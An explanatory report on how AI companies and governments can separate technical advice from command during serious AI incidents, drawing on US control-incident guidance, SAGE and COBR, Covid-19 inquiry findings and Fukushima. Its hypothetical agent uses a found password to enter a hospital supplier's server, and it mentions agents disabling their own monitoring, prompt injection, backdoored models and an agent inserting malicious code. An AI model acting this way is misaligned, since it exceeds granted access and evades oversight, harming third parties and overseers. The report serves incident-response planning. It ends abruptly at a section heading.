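# Organising technical advice and strategic command in responses to serious AI incidents

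## Serious AI incidents and who responds to them

A serious AI incident is an event in which an AI model or agent causes, or is about to cause, harm beyond what routine operations can handle. An agent is a model connected by software to tools that let it run code, send messages or log in to other systems with little supervision. The people who understand a crisis best often lack the authority to act on it. Emergency management and cybersecurity have long experience with this problem, which AI companies and governments now share, so planning for AI incidents draws on both fields.

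In a small hypothetical incident, an engineer at an AI company notices odd traffic from a test at four on a Sunday morning. The company is running forty copies of an unreleased model on long programming tasks, and one copy has had a session open for six hours on a server belonging to another firm, which sells appointment software to hospitals. The software firm does not know that anything is wrong. The copy logged in with a real password, but the engineer does not know where it found the password, whether it has changed anything on the server, whether the other thirty-nine copies are doing something similar, or whether an outsider planted instructions in something it read. She can stop that copy from her desk. Stopping all forty would throw away three weeks of work and might wipe the records of what the copy did.

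Everyone who joins the response works on one of two questions: what is happening, and what to do about it. Reading logs helps answer the first. The second needs someone who has the authority to sacrifice three weeks of work or to tell an outsider about a break-in, and who will answer for the result. The people with that authority are the command. An advisory body assesses the evidence and the options for them but has no power to choose among the options.

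Responders who misjudge how far an AI incident reaches may also misjudge how much to suspend. Japan AISI, the Japanese government's AI safety institute, warns that they may suspend far more than they need to. They could also suspend too little, for example if an engineer stops one copy of an AI system without realising that thirty-nine others are still running.

### Incident, near miss and control incident

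Definitions of an AI incident vary. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that monitors AI incidents through news reports, distinguishes incidents, which have caused harm, from hazards, which could plausibly lead to harm, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. Raunak and Cihon (2026), in *AI Incident Management*, a set of slides from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), instead classify events by whether the AI is the object of an attack or the subject, causing harm through misuse or malfunction.

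In October 2026 the US agencies NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added a narrower category in *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026). This voluntary guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. According to The Vanguard USA, CISA was thinking particularly of unreleased agents with reduced safeguards. "Super intelligence" (SI) in the title refers to the same technologies as "artificial intelligence", however capable they are. An executive order of 29 September 2026 requires US agencies to use the new term instead of the old one, as ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains.

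The agencies define an "SI control incident" (or control incident) as an occurrence in which one or more agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits the operator set. Those limits may define the scope of the task or protect human oversight, and they may be explicit or implicit. The break-in would count even if nobody at the AI company had written down that the agent must stay off hospital suppliers' servers. "Uninstructed" means that neither the operator nor an adversary directed the action. "Significant" is less precise, and the agencies leave the scoring of severity to future work.

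The same guidance defines a near miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but presented a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. If the engineer had found on the Friday that the test machines had an open path to the internet, and had closed it before any agent used it, that would have been a near miss. If an agent switches off its own monitoring inside the company and does nothing further, that is a control incident even though nobody outside has been harmed, because the agent has already breached a limit. The US definition therefore applies once a limit is breached, whereas the OECD's applies once harm occurs, and people who mix the two will miscount. Eurasia Review describes as a near miss a British test in which an agent tried to slip malicious code into a real software project and the maintainer refused it. Under the US wording, the attempt itself was probably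 a control incident.

Control incidents and serious AI incidents overlap, but neither category contains the other. If an agent strays and a working barrier stops it, routine staff may deal with the incident in an hour. A criminal who uses a model to attack a water company may cause a very serious AI incident, but it is not a control incident if the agent did exactly what its operator told it to do. The most severe kind of control incident is loss of control, which *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) describes as a failure of human oversight to adequately constrain an autonomous, general-purpose AI, with unintended and potentially catastrophic consequences.

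Lawyers writing in National Law Review expect the October definitions to shape contracts, insurance questionnaires and litigation, even though the guidance creates no legal duty.

### The AI system as source, not target

NIST, NSA and CISA distinguish cybersecurity incidents, which target a computer system or the information on it, from control incidents, whose source is an AI system. They add that one event can be both. In the invented case, the AI company has a control incident and the software firm has a cybersecurity incident. Either kind can also occur alone. Thieves who copy a model's weights (the numbers, produced by training, that make the model what it is) cause a cybersecurity incident without any agent misbehaving. An agent that makes unauthorised payments or operates machinery it should have left alone causes a control incident, which may not involve a break-in.

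A security team normally looks for an intruder and the weakness that let the intruder in. In a control incident, the "intruder" is the organisation's own program, using permissions the organisation gave it. An account may be authorised to use a tool even when the task does not justify a particular use. Eurasia Review gives the example of a purchasing agent that is allowed to compare offers but not to place an order. Access records for such an agent can look normal.

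According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, NIST is considering separate parts in its revised incident-response standard, one for cybersecurity incidents involving AI and another for misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions.

An attacker can hide commands in a web page or document that an agent will read (prompt injection), or tamper with a model so that it misbehaves on a secret signal (a backdoored model). NIST, NSA and CISA treat what the agent then does as instructed, so the attacker's commands do not count as the primary cause of a control incident. They state this rule in a footnote without arguing for it there, but the reason is easy to see. If the engineer finds that the agent read a page with a hidden order to log in to the software firm, the engineer can block the page and try to trace the attacker, and copies that never read the page are probably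 safe from this particular trick. If no such page exists, the agent arrived at the break-in by itself while pursuing its task, and thirty-nine copies of the same model on similar tasks come under suspicion.

In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, a co-founder of the security company Mitiga objects to the exclusion, calling it a blind spot for companies that may end up as victims. The objection is fair from the victim's side, because the software firm has an intruder on its server either way. The exclusion still makes sense for sorting causes afterwards, but it would do damage as a condition for starting a response. The breach is visible at once, while finding out whether someone planted instructions may take days, so a sensible plan acts on the breach and classifies the event later. This conclusion rests on argument and has not been tested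 in an AI case.

### Response, reporting and information sharing

The Frontier Model Forum's brief *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) distinguishes between sharing, reporting and response, terms that people tend to use interchangeably. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, in real time and usually with poor information. In the invented case, it covers stopping the agents and finding out what they left on the server. Incident reporting means formally notifying a designated public authority that an event meeting set criteria has happened. A law, regulation or agreement usually requires this notice, which generally goes one way, from company to authority. Information sharing is the continuing exchange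 of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society in anticipation of incidents. The AI company might tell its rivals how the agent got the password so that they can check their own test machines.

The Frontier Model Forum wants near misses and other minor warnings to be shared mostly voluntarily, and wants narrow, precise criteria for compulsory reports. Its preference deserves some caution because its members would have to make those reports, but the concern that too many trivial reports would obscure the important ones is reasonable. The Forum's brief also makes a less self-interested point, that requiring companies to report incidents does not give an authority the capacity to act on the reports. For example, an authority could receive and correctly file a company's notice but have no staff who can read an agent's logs.

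The call to the software firm does not fit neatly into this scheme. NIST, NSA and CISA place coordination with affected parties in their reporting stage, alongside notices to government. The Frontier Model Forum lists affected parties among the actors in a response. The Forum's approach is more useful for planning, because the firm cannot close the stolen account or warn its hospitals until someone calls.

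### The participants

According to the Frontier Model Forum, the affected developer's technical, legal and security teams primarily lead the response, with help from outside lawyers, forensic specialists, security contractors and, in serious cases, government agencies. This describes an incident inside a developer reasonably well, but it fits less well when an agent acts on other people's systems, because the evidence is then in several places. TechRadar points out that when a business uses an agent hosted by a vendor, the vendor holds the record of the agent's steps, while the business holds the audit logs of its own accounts, cloud services and data. The business's logs are particularly valuable because the agent did not write them.

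The table sets out eight kinds of participant, with what each is best placed to know and to do.

| Participant | What it knows | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's training history, its logs, and where copies run on the developer's systems | Stop or withdraw the model on every system it controls; change the model |
| Outside evaluator | How the model behaved under independent tests, and how those tests were set up | Halt its own tests; check the developer's explanation by repeating them |
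| Cloud provider | Machine, network and account records beyond the agent's reach | Disconnect machines, even if the developer has lost control of them |
| Deployer (an organisation that puts the agent to work) | The task and permissions it gave the agent; its own audit logs | Revoke the agent's accounts; continue the work by other means |
| Affected third party | What changed on its systems, and who depends on them | Close and restore those systems; warn its customers |
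| Government AI institute | How models from several developers compare | Give government a technical judgement independent of the developer |
| Cyber agency | Reports from other victims; intelligence about attackers | Warn organisations that the incident has not yet reached |
| Central crisis unit (the office that coordinates a government in an emergency, such as COBR in Britain) | The demands on all departments, and effects outside technology | Bring ministers together; settle conflicts between departments |

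The evidence for these rows is uneven. PYMNTS's *Tech Giants Open Frontier AI Models to Federal National Security Tests* reports that the US government AI institute, then called CAISI and now CAISSI, had completed more than 40 pre-release evaluations of models, some of which were still unreleased. Its staff might therefore recognise a model that the public has never seen. CISA receives cybersecurity incident reports under existing legal duties. According to National Law Review's summary, the October guidance invites developers to voluntarily send details of control incidents and near misses to CAISSI and to a centre at the National Security Agency. The rows for the cloud provider and the central crisis unit are mostly inferred from what such bodies control.

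A row in the table may also contain several people with different jobs. For organisations that deploy AI, Japan AISI addresses its guidance to the chief AI officer, the chief information security officer and specialist response teams. One organisation may also appear in two rows. If an outside evaluator had been running the forty copies on its own machines, its staff would have seen the traffic first, and the developer would have learned of the break-in by telephone.

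Different organisations hold the powers to stop an agent, just as they hold different knowledge about it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a warning from participants at a NIST workshop that isolating one machine may not end an agent's activity, because agents can reach many tools and connected services. In the invented case, the cloud provider can disconnect its machine, but only the software firm can cancel the password on its own server. If the agent left a program running on that server, disconnecting the cloud provider's machine will not remove it.

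The responsibilities of developers, deployers and users still need clarifying, according to *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), NIST's announcement of the report from that workshop. More than 400 people attended the workshop in May 2026, and ExecutiveGov reports that participants also saw a need for stronger contract terms on when vendors must notify each other. Until those terms exist, the engineer's company may have to work out during an incident whom to call at its cloud provider and what it can ask them to do.

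### Strategic, tactical and operational command

If the developer's technical, legal and security teams lead the response, it is still unclear which of them can overrule the others. The lawyers may want to preserve every record while the security team wants to shut the system down. British emergency services handle such conflicts by dividing command into strategic (gold), tactical (silver) and operational (bronze) levels. Military writers instead place the operational level between the strategic and the tactical. The case for using the British scheme in AI incidents rests on an analogy with the emergency services.

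Strategic command sets the aims and accepts the risks. In the invented case, the chief executive holds this role and decides that preventing further harm to outsiders comes before the test, and that the company will stop all forty copies and accept the loss of three weeks' work. Technical skill cannot settle that choice, because it involves weighing the company's money against other people's safety.

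Tactical command plans how to meet the aims. The company's incident lead decides to cut the network connection of all forty copies at once, save their memory and logs, and only then shut them down. Shutting them down first would be quicker, but it could destroy the evidence of what the agent left on the software firm's server.

Operational command carries out the plan, and this too involves judgement. The engineer discovers that three copies use an older network connection that does not respond to the instruction to disconnect. She switches off their machines, which loses the copies' memory. The chief executive's aim puts outsiders' safety first, so the engineer can make that choice without waking anyone.

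The levels describe types of decisions, not ranks. One person in a small company may work at two levels, and every large organisation in the response will have its own set of levels. If the appointment software starts to fail in hospitals across the country, the central crisis unit will set the government's aims, such as keeping emergency departments open, and the AI company's chief executive will have no authority over those aims.

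## Why technical advice is kept apart from command

The chief executive who must decide whether to stop one copy of an AI agent or all forty probably cannot read the agent's logs, and has to rely on someone who can. British emergency planners put such technical experts in a separate advisory body. Four premises support this arrangement. The evidence for them comes from outside AI, mostly from the Covid-19 pandemic, and some of it is weak.

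### The argument for separation

The first premise is that people judge evidence less well when they also have to defend a decision that rests on it. Suppose the AI company's head of security decides to stop only the copy that broke in. A few hours later, the chief executive asks the same person whether the other thirty-nine copies are safe to leave running. Any sign that they are unsafe is also a sign that the earlier decision was a mistake. An honest person may well report it anyway, but the head of security will probably interpret an ambiguous log entry more favourably than a colleague with no stake in the decision would.

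The closest case from the pandemic is in Northern Ireland. Michael McBride, the chief medical officer, advised ministers, was responsible for public health policy and helped run the response. He told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that it almost seemed as if he were trying to wear two hats, but maintained that his professional advice was independent. In *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*, her report on political decision-making, the inquiry's chair, Hallett (2025), found it difficult to see how he could have advised ministers without reflecting his department's position and interests, and recommended that the post lose its managerial duties. She cites no example of advice he skewed to suit the department when making that recommendation, so the case supports the worry about incentives but does not prove that separation produces better assessments.

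Technical skill also gives nobody special authority to weigh the other considerations in a decision, such as three weeks of work against the safety of outsiders. Defenders of SAGE, the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies that advises British ministers, argued in a 2024 submission to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry that balancing the competing considerations in a pandemic is the job of elected politicians.

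Advisers should still consider costs. Under the UK Government's *SAGE Guidance* (2024), scientists who propose a solution should also estimate its costs and describe its practical limits. Ministers then decide whether to accept those costs.

The premise is weaker for companies than for governments. It shows that expertise does not entitle the engineer to decide, but not that the chief executive is entitled to. Voters elect the politicians who run a government, whereas the hospitals had no part in choosing the chief executive, who also has a financial interest in the test. When a decision mainly affects outsiders, the argument therefore supports a decision-maker outside the company as much as one at the top of it.

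Someone identifiable must also answer for the choice. If twelve engineers and executives agree to leave the copies running and a hospital then loses its records, each can blame the others. Keeping the advisers out of the decision makes it clearer who made it. It also protects the advisers, who can report an unwelcome probability without being blamed for what others do about it. Hallett wants scientists to have a "protected space" to give objective advice while ministers remain accountable.

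Finally, experts need uninterrupted time with the evidence. Six hours of an agent's activity may take most of a day to read properly, and experts will read it badly if executives phone every ten minutes. There is good evidence from the pandemic that interruption does harm. Government departments often sent requests directly to SAGE's sub-groups, and Catherine Noakes, who chaired the environmental modelling sub-group, recalled "almost impossible timescales". Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser at the time, said that requests for very specific scenarios overwhelmed the group that modelled the epidemic.

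However, these scientists had no part in command, so separation alone was not enough to protect their time. Chris Whitty, the chief medical officer for England, told the inquiry that it would have helped to have an early clearing house in which senior scientists and policymakers sorted the requests. An AI company will have the same problem if it sets up a separate advisory body but lets every executive message its members.

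### SAGE and COBR

The British system is the clearest working model of keeping technical advice apart from command. COBR, the crisis committee named after the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms, agrees the central government's response to a major emergency, and the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) advises it. The process in the UK Government's guidance is roughly as follows.

1. The Prime Minister's Office activates COBR after consulting the Cabinet Office and the department that leads on the type of emergency. Most emergencies never get this far.
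2. COBR decides whether it needs SAGE, and no other body can activate it. Not every emergency raises scientific questions that ministers must settle together.
3. A secretariat, normally from the Government Office for Science, makes the practical arrangements and brings the experts together. If the risk is a known one, officials should already have a list of likely participants.
4. The Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs the meetings. In a health emergency the chief medical officer may co-chair.
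5. Sub-groups do the detailed work, and SAGE reviews it. At least one member of each sub-group attends the relevant SAGE meetings and reports back in both directions.
6. The secretariat sends the results to COBR's staff. One team there maintains a single picture of the situation for everyone, and another combines the science with legal, intelligence and other advice to set out the options.
7. The Chief Scientific Adviser usually speaks for SAGE when ministers meet in COBR, and must be able to explain the full range of its views, including those from other specialities. The ministers then decide collectively.

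The SAGE secretariat checks that the group draws on a suitable range of expertise and keeps its work directed at decisions that ministers face. It also keeps the minutes and tells participants what they may say in public. Officials from government departments can attend as observers. They may ask a question or clarify a point but otherwise only listen, so that people close to the decision can hear the scientific argument without steering it.

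The rule that COBR acts first has one exception. If a risk is growing and COBR has not yet met, the Chief Scientific Adviser may call a "precautionary SAGE", as Vallance did for Covid-19 on 22 January 2020. This exception is sensible because a group that cannot give orders can do little harm by meeting too early. An AI company could adopt it by letting its senior technical adviser convene the advisory body when they suspect an incident, before any executive has accepted that there is one.

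Sending all advice through one or two spokespeople can leave ministers unable to question the other experts. Nicola Sturgeon, then First Minister of Scotland, set up a separate Scottish advisory group partly because her government had no opportunity to question SAGE's participants directly. Jonathan Van-Tam, a deputy chief medical officer, defended using spokespeople, arguing that a prime minister who heard a range of opinions would ask which expert to believe and end up relying on one person's view.

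The choice of experts also rests with very few people. Vallance and Whitty drew up the first list for Covid-19 with the secretariat, and Vallance acknowledged a tendency to appoint scientists who were already known. Leon Danon, a modeller at the University of Bristol, thought that two London institutions dominated the modelling group and that this made its advice less robust. In its response to the inquiry, the UK Government (2026) said that it already keeps a register of experts and that during 2026 it will revise how it selects them.

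Local commanders have their own advisers. In a serious local emergency, the responding agencies form a Strategic Coordinating Group, which can activate a Science and Technical Advice Cell (STAC). This follows a principle in the UK Government's *The Amber Book* (2025), the manual for central government's response to crises, that the lowest appropriate level should take each decision. If an emergency also needs a national scientific advisory group, the STAC normally starts work first, because it takes time to assemble eminent scientists for the national group and because the need for national decisions may not be obvious at first.

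The STAC and SAGE exchange information and should resolve or explain any differences in their advice. But a STAC never becomes a sub-committee of SAGE. It continues to answer to local commanders, while SAGE answers to COBR. The two may properly give different advice, as happened in the 2009 flu pandemic, when local hotspots were advised to respond differently from the rest of the country.

This arrangement needs many experts. The UK Government's guidance warns that when several groups want the same experts, the most suitable ones cannot attend every group and the quality of advice falls. The shortage was acute in Northern Ireland, where Ian Young, the health department's chief scientific adviser, was ill from 12 February to 23 March 2020. Northern Ireland had no advisory group to interpret SAGE's work for its ministers until he set one up on 27 April. An AI company may have only a handful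 of people who can explain a new model's behaviour. If two are on leave and a third is busy disconnecting machines, nobody may be left to staff a separate advisory body.

### Specialists inside the command organisation

The US uses a different design, the Incident Command System. Fire services in California developed it in the 1970s after crews from different agencies struggled to work together on wildfires, and it is now the national standard for incidents of all sizes. One incident commander runs the response, or a small unified command does if several agencies share responsibility. Four sections report to the commander. Operations carries out the response, planning gathers information and drafts the next plan, logistics finds people and equipment, and finance and administration tracks costs.

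Technical specialists work inside this structure. A chemist at a tanker fire would usually join the planning section, but the commander can also assign the chemist to operations or another part of the organisation. The chemist works for a section chief on a plan whose aims the commander has already set, and does not decide whether to evacuate the neighbourhood. The American system keeps the British rule about who decides, but not the organisational separation between advisers and commanders.

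Under this arrangement, the chemist hears the plan while it is taking shape and can object before anyone has become attached to it. The commander can ask questions in person, so the chemist does not have to guess what the commander wants to know. When the system has a single commander, it also satisfies the premise about accountability better than COBR, whose ministers decide collectively.

The system gives up protection for the specialist's independence and time. A specialist whose section chief wrote the plan has some reason not to find fault with it, and a specialist who is close at hand will get small jobs. If the engineer in the invented case worked in a planning section, she might spend the morning helping to save the copies' memory when she should be finding out whether any of them had broken in elsewhere. Her doubts might also never reach anyone above the commander.

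The American system also allows one useful exception to the rule that advisers do not give orders. A safety officer, who advises the commander on hazards to responders, can stop an unsafe act on the spot. This power is agreed beforehand and limited to stopping such acts. An AI company could reasonably give its advisers a similar power.

Comparing the two systems is a little unfair, because the Incident Command System mainly runs work at or near the scene, while SAGE advises ministers who may be hundreds of miles away. The STAC is a closer British equivalent to the Incident Command System. These different purposes suggest that an AI company might be able to use both approaches. It could put a few specialists alongside the incident lead, where speed matters most, and keep a separate group for the chief executive, whose decisions are fewer and harder to reverse. This suggestion rests on argument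 alone, and it would not suit a company with too few experts to staff both groups.

### Ministers and SAGE during Covid-19

SAGE met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022, and more than 350 scientists contributed to its work. Hallett concluded that the mechanism worked well and did not need fundamental change, but she also heard evidence of the difficulties a separate advisory body can face.

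Keeping advice separate from command takes time. SAGE's minutes gave a central view of the science, agreed among several disciplines. Graham Medley, who co-chaired the modelling group, estimated that reaching this consensus delayed the advice by at most two days, and Hallett judged the delay worthwhile. Even so, the delay mattered, because an outbreak that doubles every three days grows by nearly 60 per cent in two days. If an AI agent can do its damage in an hour, such a delay would make the advice useless for the first decisions.

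Even so, the pandemic's longest delays had other causes. Separating advice from command can protect the quality of the advice, but it cannot ensure that governments use it. Hallett called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 report core decision making and political governance*, her statement on publishing the findings. Scientists had by then seen the warning signs, but all four UK governments failed to appreciate how serious they were. She cited evidence that a lockdown one week earlier would have reduced deaths in England's first wave by 48 per cent, or about 23,000. That figure is an estimate of what would have happened, so it is less certain than a count, but it suggests that two days of scientific discussion mattered less than the longer delays. *Lessons from the UK's handling of Covid-19* (2022), an article in the journal *Contemporary Social Science*, similarly argues that Britain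 had strong expertise and a sophisticated advisory system, but that its government failed at critical times to take adequate account of the evidence.

Advice also did not always reach ministers because the government set up new ministerial groups in mid-March 2020. For about two months, SAGE no longer had a clear route into all the places where ministers were making decisions. Vallance said that scientists presented their advice directly in Downing Street meetings, but that it was less clear how it reached the new groups. The route improved after a simpler structure replaced the groups in May. A company that reorganises its command during an incident can expect similar confusion unless it tells its advisers whom they now advise.

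A more fundamental objection is that advice and politics cannot be cleanly separated, because choosing which question to study is already a political act. John Edmunds, one of SAGE's modellers, said that the modelling group was slow to examine lockdowns in detail and spent less time on them in early March 2020 than it should have, because it was not clear to him that such radical measures were politically acceptable. Nobody had to forbid the work for the scientists' guess about what ministers would tolerate to shape the evidence that ministers later received.

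The same thing could easily happen in the invented case. The chief executive might ask whether it is safe to leave thirty-nine copies running until Monday. Because the question is worded that way, the advisers may work hard on it and never mention the best option, which is to cut the copies' network connection and keep most of the three weeks' work.

Hallett proposes that governments tell their advisers more about their aims. She found that unclear objectives and unstated "red lines" had made the advice less useful and the modelling too conservative. This would probably help, but scientists who know that ministers have ruled out a lockdown may study it even less than scientists who merely suspect it. A better rule might be for command to state its aims and limits, and for the advisers to assess at least one option beyond those limits. Advisers should also be free to raise questions that nobody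 has asked. The Scottish government commissioned about 80 per cent of its advisory group's work, but the group raised its own questions on eight occasions, and its chair considered this freedom a strength.

The separation also deprived advisers of feedback that would have helped them improve their advice. Whitty and Vallance were careful not to report ministers' private discussions to SAGE. This shielded the science from political influence, but left participants unsure what had happened to their work. James Rubin, who chaired the behavioural science group, said that its advice often seemed to vanish into "a black hole".

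Critics also object that a separate group of experts lets leaders hide their responsibility for decisions. Between 17 March and 17 April 2020, UK government speakers used some version of the phrase "following the science" at 15 of 30 press conferences. Alex Thomas, an expert witness on government, described it as a shield that ministers used to conceal their own part in unpopular decisions. Robin Swann, then Northern Ireland's health minister, disagreed, saying that politicians had considered the scientists' advice and then made the decisions themselves. Hallett found that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability and might have contributed to the abuse some scientists suffered.

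This objection is partly right, since a minister can only claim to be following the scientists if the scientists appear to be a separate authority. But merging the two groups would not remove the temptation to shift blame, because a minister on a joint committee could blame the committee. It would also make the blame harder to check. With separate bodies, an outsider can at least compare what the advisers wrote with what the decision-maker chose.

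That comparison is possible only if governments publish the advice. The government released the first SAGE papers on 20 March 2020 and the minutes of all its meetings on 29 May, but it did not publish the economic advice that ministers were also receiving, so science looked like the only influence on decisions even when economic concerns had weighed heavily. Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice in major emergencies, with exceptions for matters such as national security. The UK Government agreed that transparency was important but kept a good deal of discretion. It said it will publish SAGE's papers "as and when appropriate", and it made no specific commitment on economic advice in its answer to that recommendation.

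During an incident, an AI company can rarely publish its advisers' findings, because they might show an attacker how to repeat the break-in. But it can require the chief executive to record the reasons for a decision separately from the technical assessment, so that a board or regulator can later see which parts came from the experts.

### Political leaders and the plant at Fukushima

The failure at Fukushima was nearly the opposite, since the political leader got too involved in the technical work. On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, and the reactors began to overheat. The nearby emergency centre, where officials were supposed to coordinate the response, could not function properly. Naoto Kan, the prime minister, who had studied applied physics, could not get satisfactory answers in Tokyo about why the plant had not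 yet released pressure from one of the reactors. So the next morning he flew to the plant by helicopter and questioned its manager, Masao Yoshida, himself.

An independent commission appointed by Japan's parliament concluded in 2012 that the prime minister's office had disrupted the chain of command by intervening directly, and had taken up the time of people who were trying to control the reactors. On the evening of Kan's visit, for example, Yoshida's crew had started pumping seawater into the first reactor to cool it. An executive of TEPCO, the plant's owner, who was stationed at the prime minister's office, telephoned Yoshida and told him to stop because Kan had not yet approved the step. Yoshida pretended to obey and had his crew continue. The reactor's fuel had probably melted already, so a pause might have changed little, but the plant's manager had to deceive his superiors to do what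 he thought was right.

Fukushima is good evidence that strategic command should leave operational choices alone, but much weaker evidence that the people who understand a system should have no authority over it. People often cite the accident as a reason to keep leaders away from technical staff, which is a broader conclusion than it supports. Yoshida was an operational commander rather than an adviser, and he understood the reactors better than anyone in Tokyo. The response benefited from his having both that knowledge and, in practice, the power to act on it.

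Kan made the trip because his official advisers, including the nuclear regulator and the head of an expert safety commission, could not tell him what was happening at the plant. One lesson of the accident is that a leader will bypass an advisory body that cannot answer urgent questions. In a review ten years later, the Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (2022) found that Japan's response to Covid-19 had again lacked an effective command structure in the prime minister's office. It also criticised a conservatism that prevented partnerships between politicians and scientists, which suggests that keeping the two further apart would not have solved Japan's problem. In the invented case, a chief executive who has heard nothing from the advisory body by mid-morning will probably walk over to the engineer's desk, and the engineer will have to stop reading the logs to explain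 them.

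## Advice and command inside an AI company

A company can decide before an incident whom the chief executive should ask for advice and who may act without asking first. Most of the evidence on how to do this comes from company policies, government guidance and argument, and very little comes from observing how different arrangements worked in real AI incidents.

### Assigning the roles

The incident commander runs the response. They assign the work, keep one list of what the responders know and have tried, and can order a temporary stop. In the British scheme, this role is mostly tactical command. It requires practice in running incidents more than skill in machine learning. A company needs several people trained for the role because a serious incident will last longer than one person can stay awake.

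An executive accepts risk on the company's behalf. The chief executive holds this strategic role in the invented case, and the plan should name a deputy for times when the chief executive cannot be reached. The deputy should not be the head of the training programme, because that person would be deciding whether to discard three weeks of their own work.

The technical advisory group works out what the agent did and what each option would probably lead to. The people who know a new model best are usually the ones who built it, so they have a stake in the group's findings, but a group without them may misread the logs. One solution is for the builders to give evidence and answer questions while someone else writes the assessment.

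The board oversees the executive. Directors know too little of the detail to run the response to an incident, but they can ask whether the executive followed the plan and can reverse a decision whose effects will last for weeks. They need to be able to contact the advisory body directly, because otherwise they can oversee only what the chief executive chooses to show them.

Lawyers advise on legal duties, and communications staff advise on wording. Both have good reason to care what the technical group writes, since a sentence such as "the agent probably reached other firms" may appear in court or in a newspaper. They can advise the executive on whether and when to publish that sentence, but they should not change "probably" to "possibly". If the advisory body sends its findings to command and the lawyers at the same time and keeps the original, any later softening will at least be visible.

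Normal legal caution makes this separation harder. Lawyers writing in National Law Review note that the October 2026 guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does not cover legal privilege, which lets a company keep certain communications with its lawyers out of court. They suggest that companies should, where appropriate, run investigations and write after-action reports under a lawyer's direction. But the guidance recommends giving timelines and transcripts to responders at affected organisations, and the software firm needs these quickly. A company could keep a plain technical chronology that it is willing to share and put its legal analysis in a separate document. It should take legal advice on this arrangement before an incident, because the engineer recording events on Sunday morning cannot wait for a legal opinion on which document to use.

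### Role assignment in ordinary security teams

Companies that use AI but don't develop it can start with a simpler scheme. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), written mainly for security teams, includes a sample matrix that divides five activities among an incident commander, an AI engineer, lawyers and communications staff. For each activity, it shows who is accountable for the result, who does the work, who gives advice and who is only kept informed.

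The incident commander is accountable for declaring an incident and for taking a model offline, while the engineer carries out both. The engineer also carries out the technical investigation and is accountable for it. The commander only advises on the investigation, and the lawyers and communications staff only hear about it, so nobody outside the technical team has a formal means of steering the findings. The lawyers advise before a model goes offline and are accountable for external communications.

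This arrangement is sensible for, for example, a bank whose customer chatbot has started giving out wrong account details. The commander takes the chatbot offline, the engineer restores last month's version, and the bank goes without the chatbot for a morning. The Coalition for Secure AI presents the matrix as an example for each organisation to adapt, and a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable models) would have to adapt it considerably.

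The matrix includes no executive or board, so nobody in it can accept a large risk for the company. It also makes the engineer responsible for both the investigation and the shutdown. In the invented case, she would have to stop reading the logs to disconnect machines, so the previous section's argument for protecting experts' time applies to her. A frontier developer needs at least two people for those jobs, and preferably two teams.

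There is also no separate entry for warning another organisation that an agent has entered its systems. The nearest activity is external communications, which the lawyers are accountable for. A lawyer worried about liability might reasonably want to confirm every detail before anyone phones the software firm, and the agent's stolen password would still work in the meantime. The incident commander should therefore be accountable for giving the warning.

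The framework concentrates on attackers who exploit AI systems. When the company's own agent causes the incident, investigators may also have to doubt their tools, because many investigators will use the same model to read the logs. According to National Law Review, the October guidance recommends that humans verify the key facts and that models from a different family cross-check them. An advisory body should therefore arrange access to another developer's model in advance.

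### Four decisions

The table shows one way a frontier developer could assign four common decisions. It adapts the coalition's method to the roles described above and is supported only by argument.

| Decision | Advises | Decides | Acts | Is informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | Any technical colleague within reach | Engineer on duty | Engineer on duty | Incident commander; advisory body |
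| Withdraw a model from customers | Advisory body on the danger; customer and legal staff on who depends on the model | Executive who accepts risk | Operations staff, under the incident commander | Board; customers; government contacts |
| Halt a training run | Advisory body on the danger; head of the run on what a halt would cost or destroy | Incident commander for a short pause; executive for a longer one | Staff who run the training machines | Board; research teams |
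| Notify outsiders | Advisory body on the facts; lawyers on legal duties; communications staff on wording | Incident commander for a warning to a victim; executive for a public statement | A named contact for victims; communications staff for the public | Board |

An engineer should not need permission to pause one agent, because a mistaken pause does little harm. OpenAI adopted a similar principle in August 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), OpenAI's monitoring system sends likely violations of critical security boundaries to the safety, security and research teams. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The rule applies when a sufficiently capable model uses tools during tests or one kind of training.

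Anyone who wants the activity to continue therefore has to show that it is safe, and nobody has to wake an executive. One weakness is that three teams share the duty. A plan should name who makes the final decision if, for example, the security team wants to pause an experiment and the research team that designed it wants another hour. Technical systems can now stop an activity much faster than teams can discuss whether to stop it. According to *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026), a central OpenAI system called Control Room can cut off a research job's access to a model within 35 seconds of an instruction.

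Withdrawing a model from customers can itself cause harm. If hospitals use it to sort urgent referrals, for example, suddenly losing it may delay treatment. The executive should decide whether to withdraw the model after hearing from someone who knows which customers have no substitute. If the model is doing serious damage and neither the executive nor the deputy can be reached, the incident commander should have standing authority to withdraw it.

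A halt to training starts as a tactical decision and becomes a strategic one as its consequences grow. The incident commander can pause a run overnight and lose a little computing time. The two-week pause in part of OpenAI's training that Help Net Security describes is strategic because it delays products and may affect the company's position against its rivals.

If a law requires the company to report to a public authority within a set time, the legal team sends the report and the executive cannot stop it. The table covers only messages to outsiders that the company can choose not to send.

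### OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group

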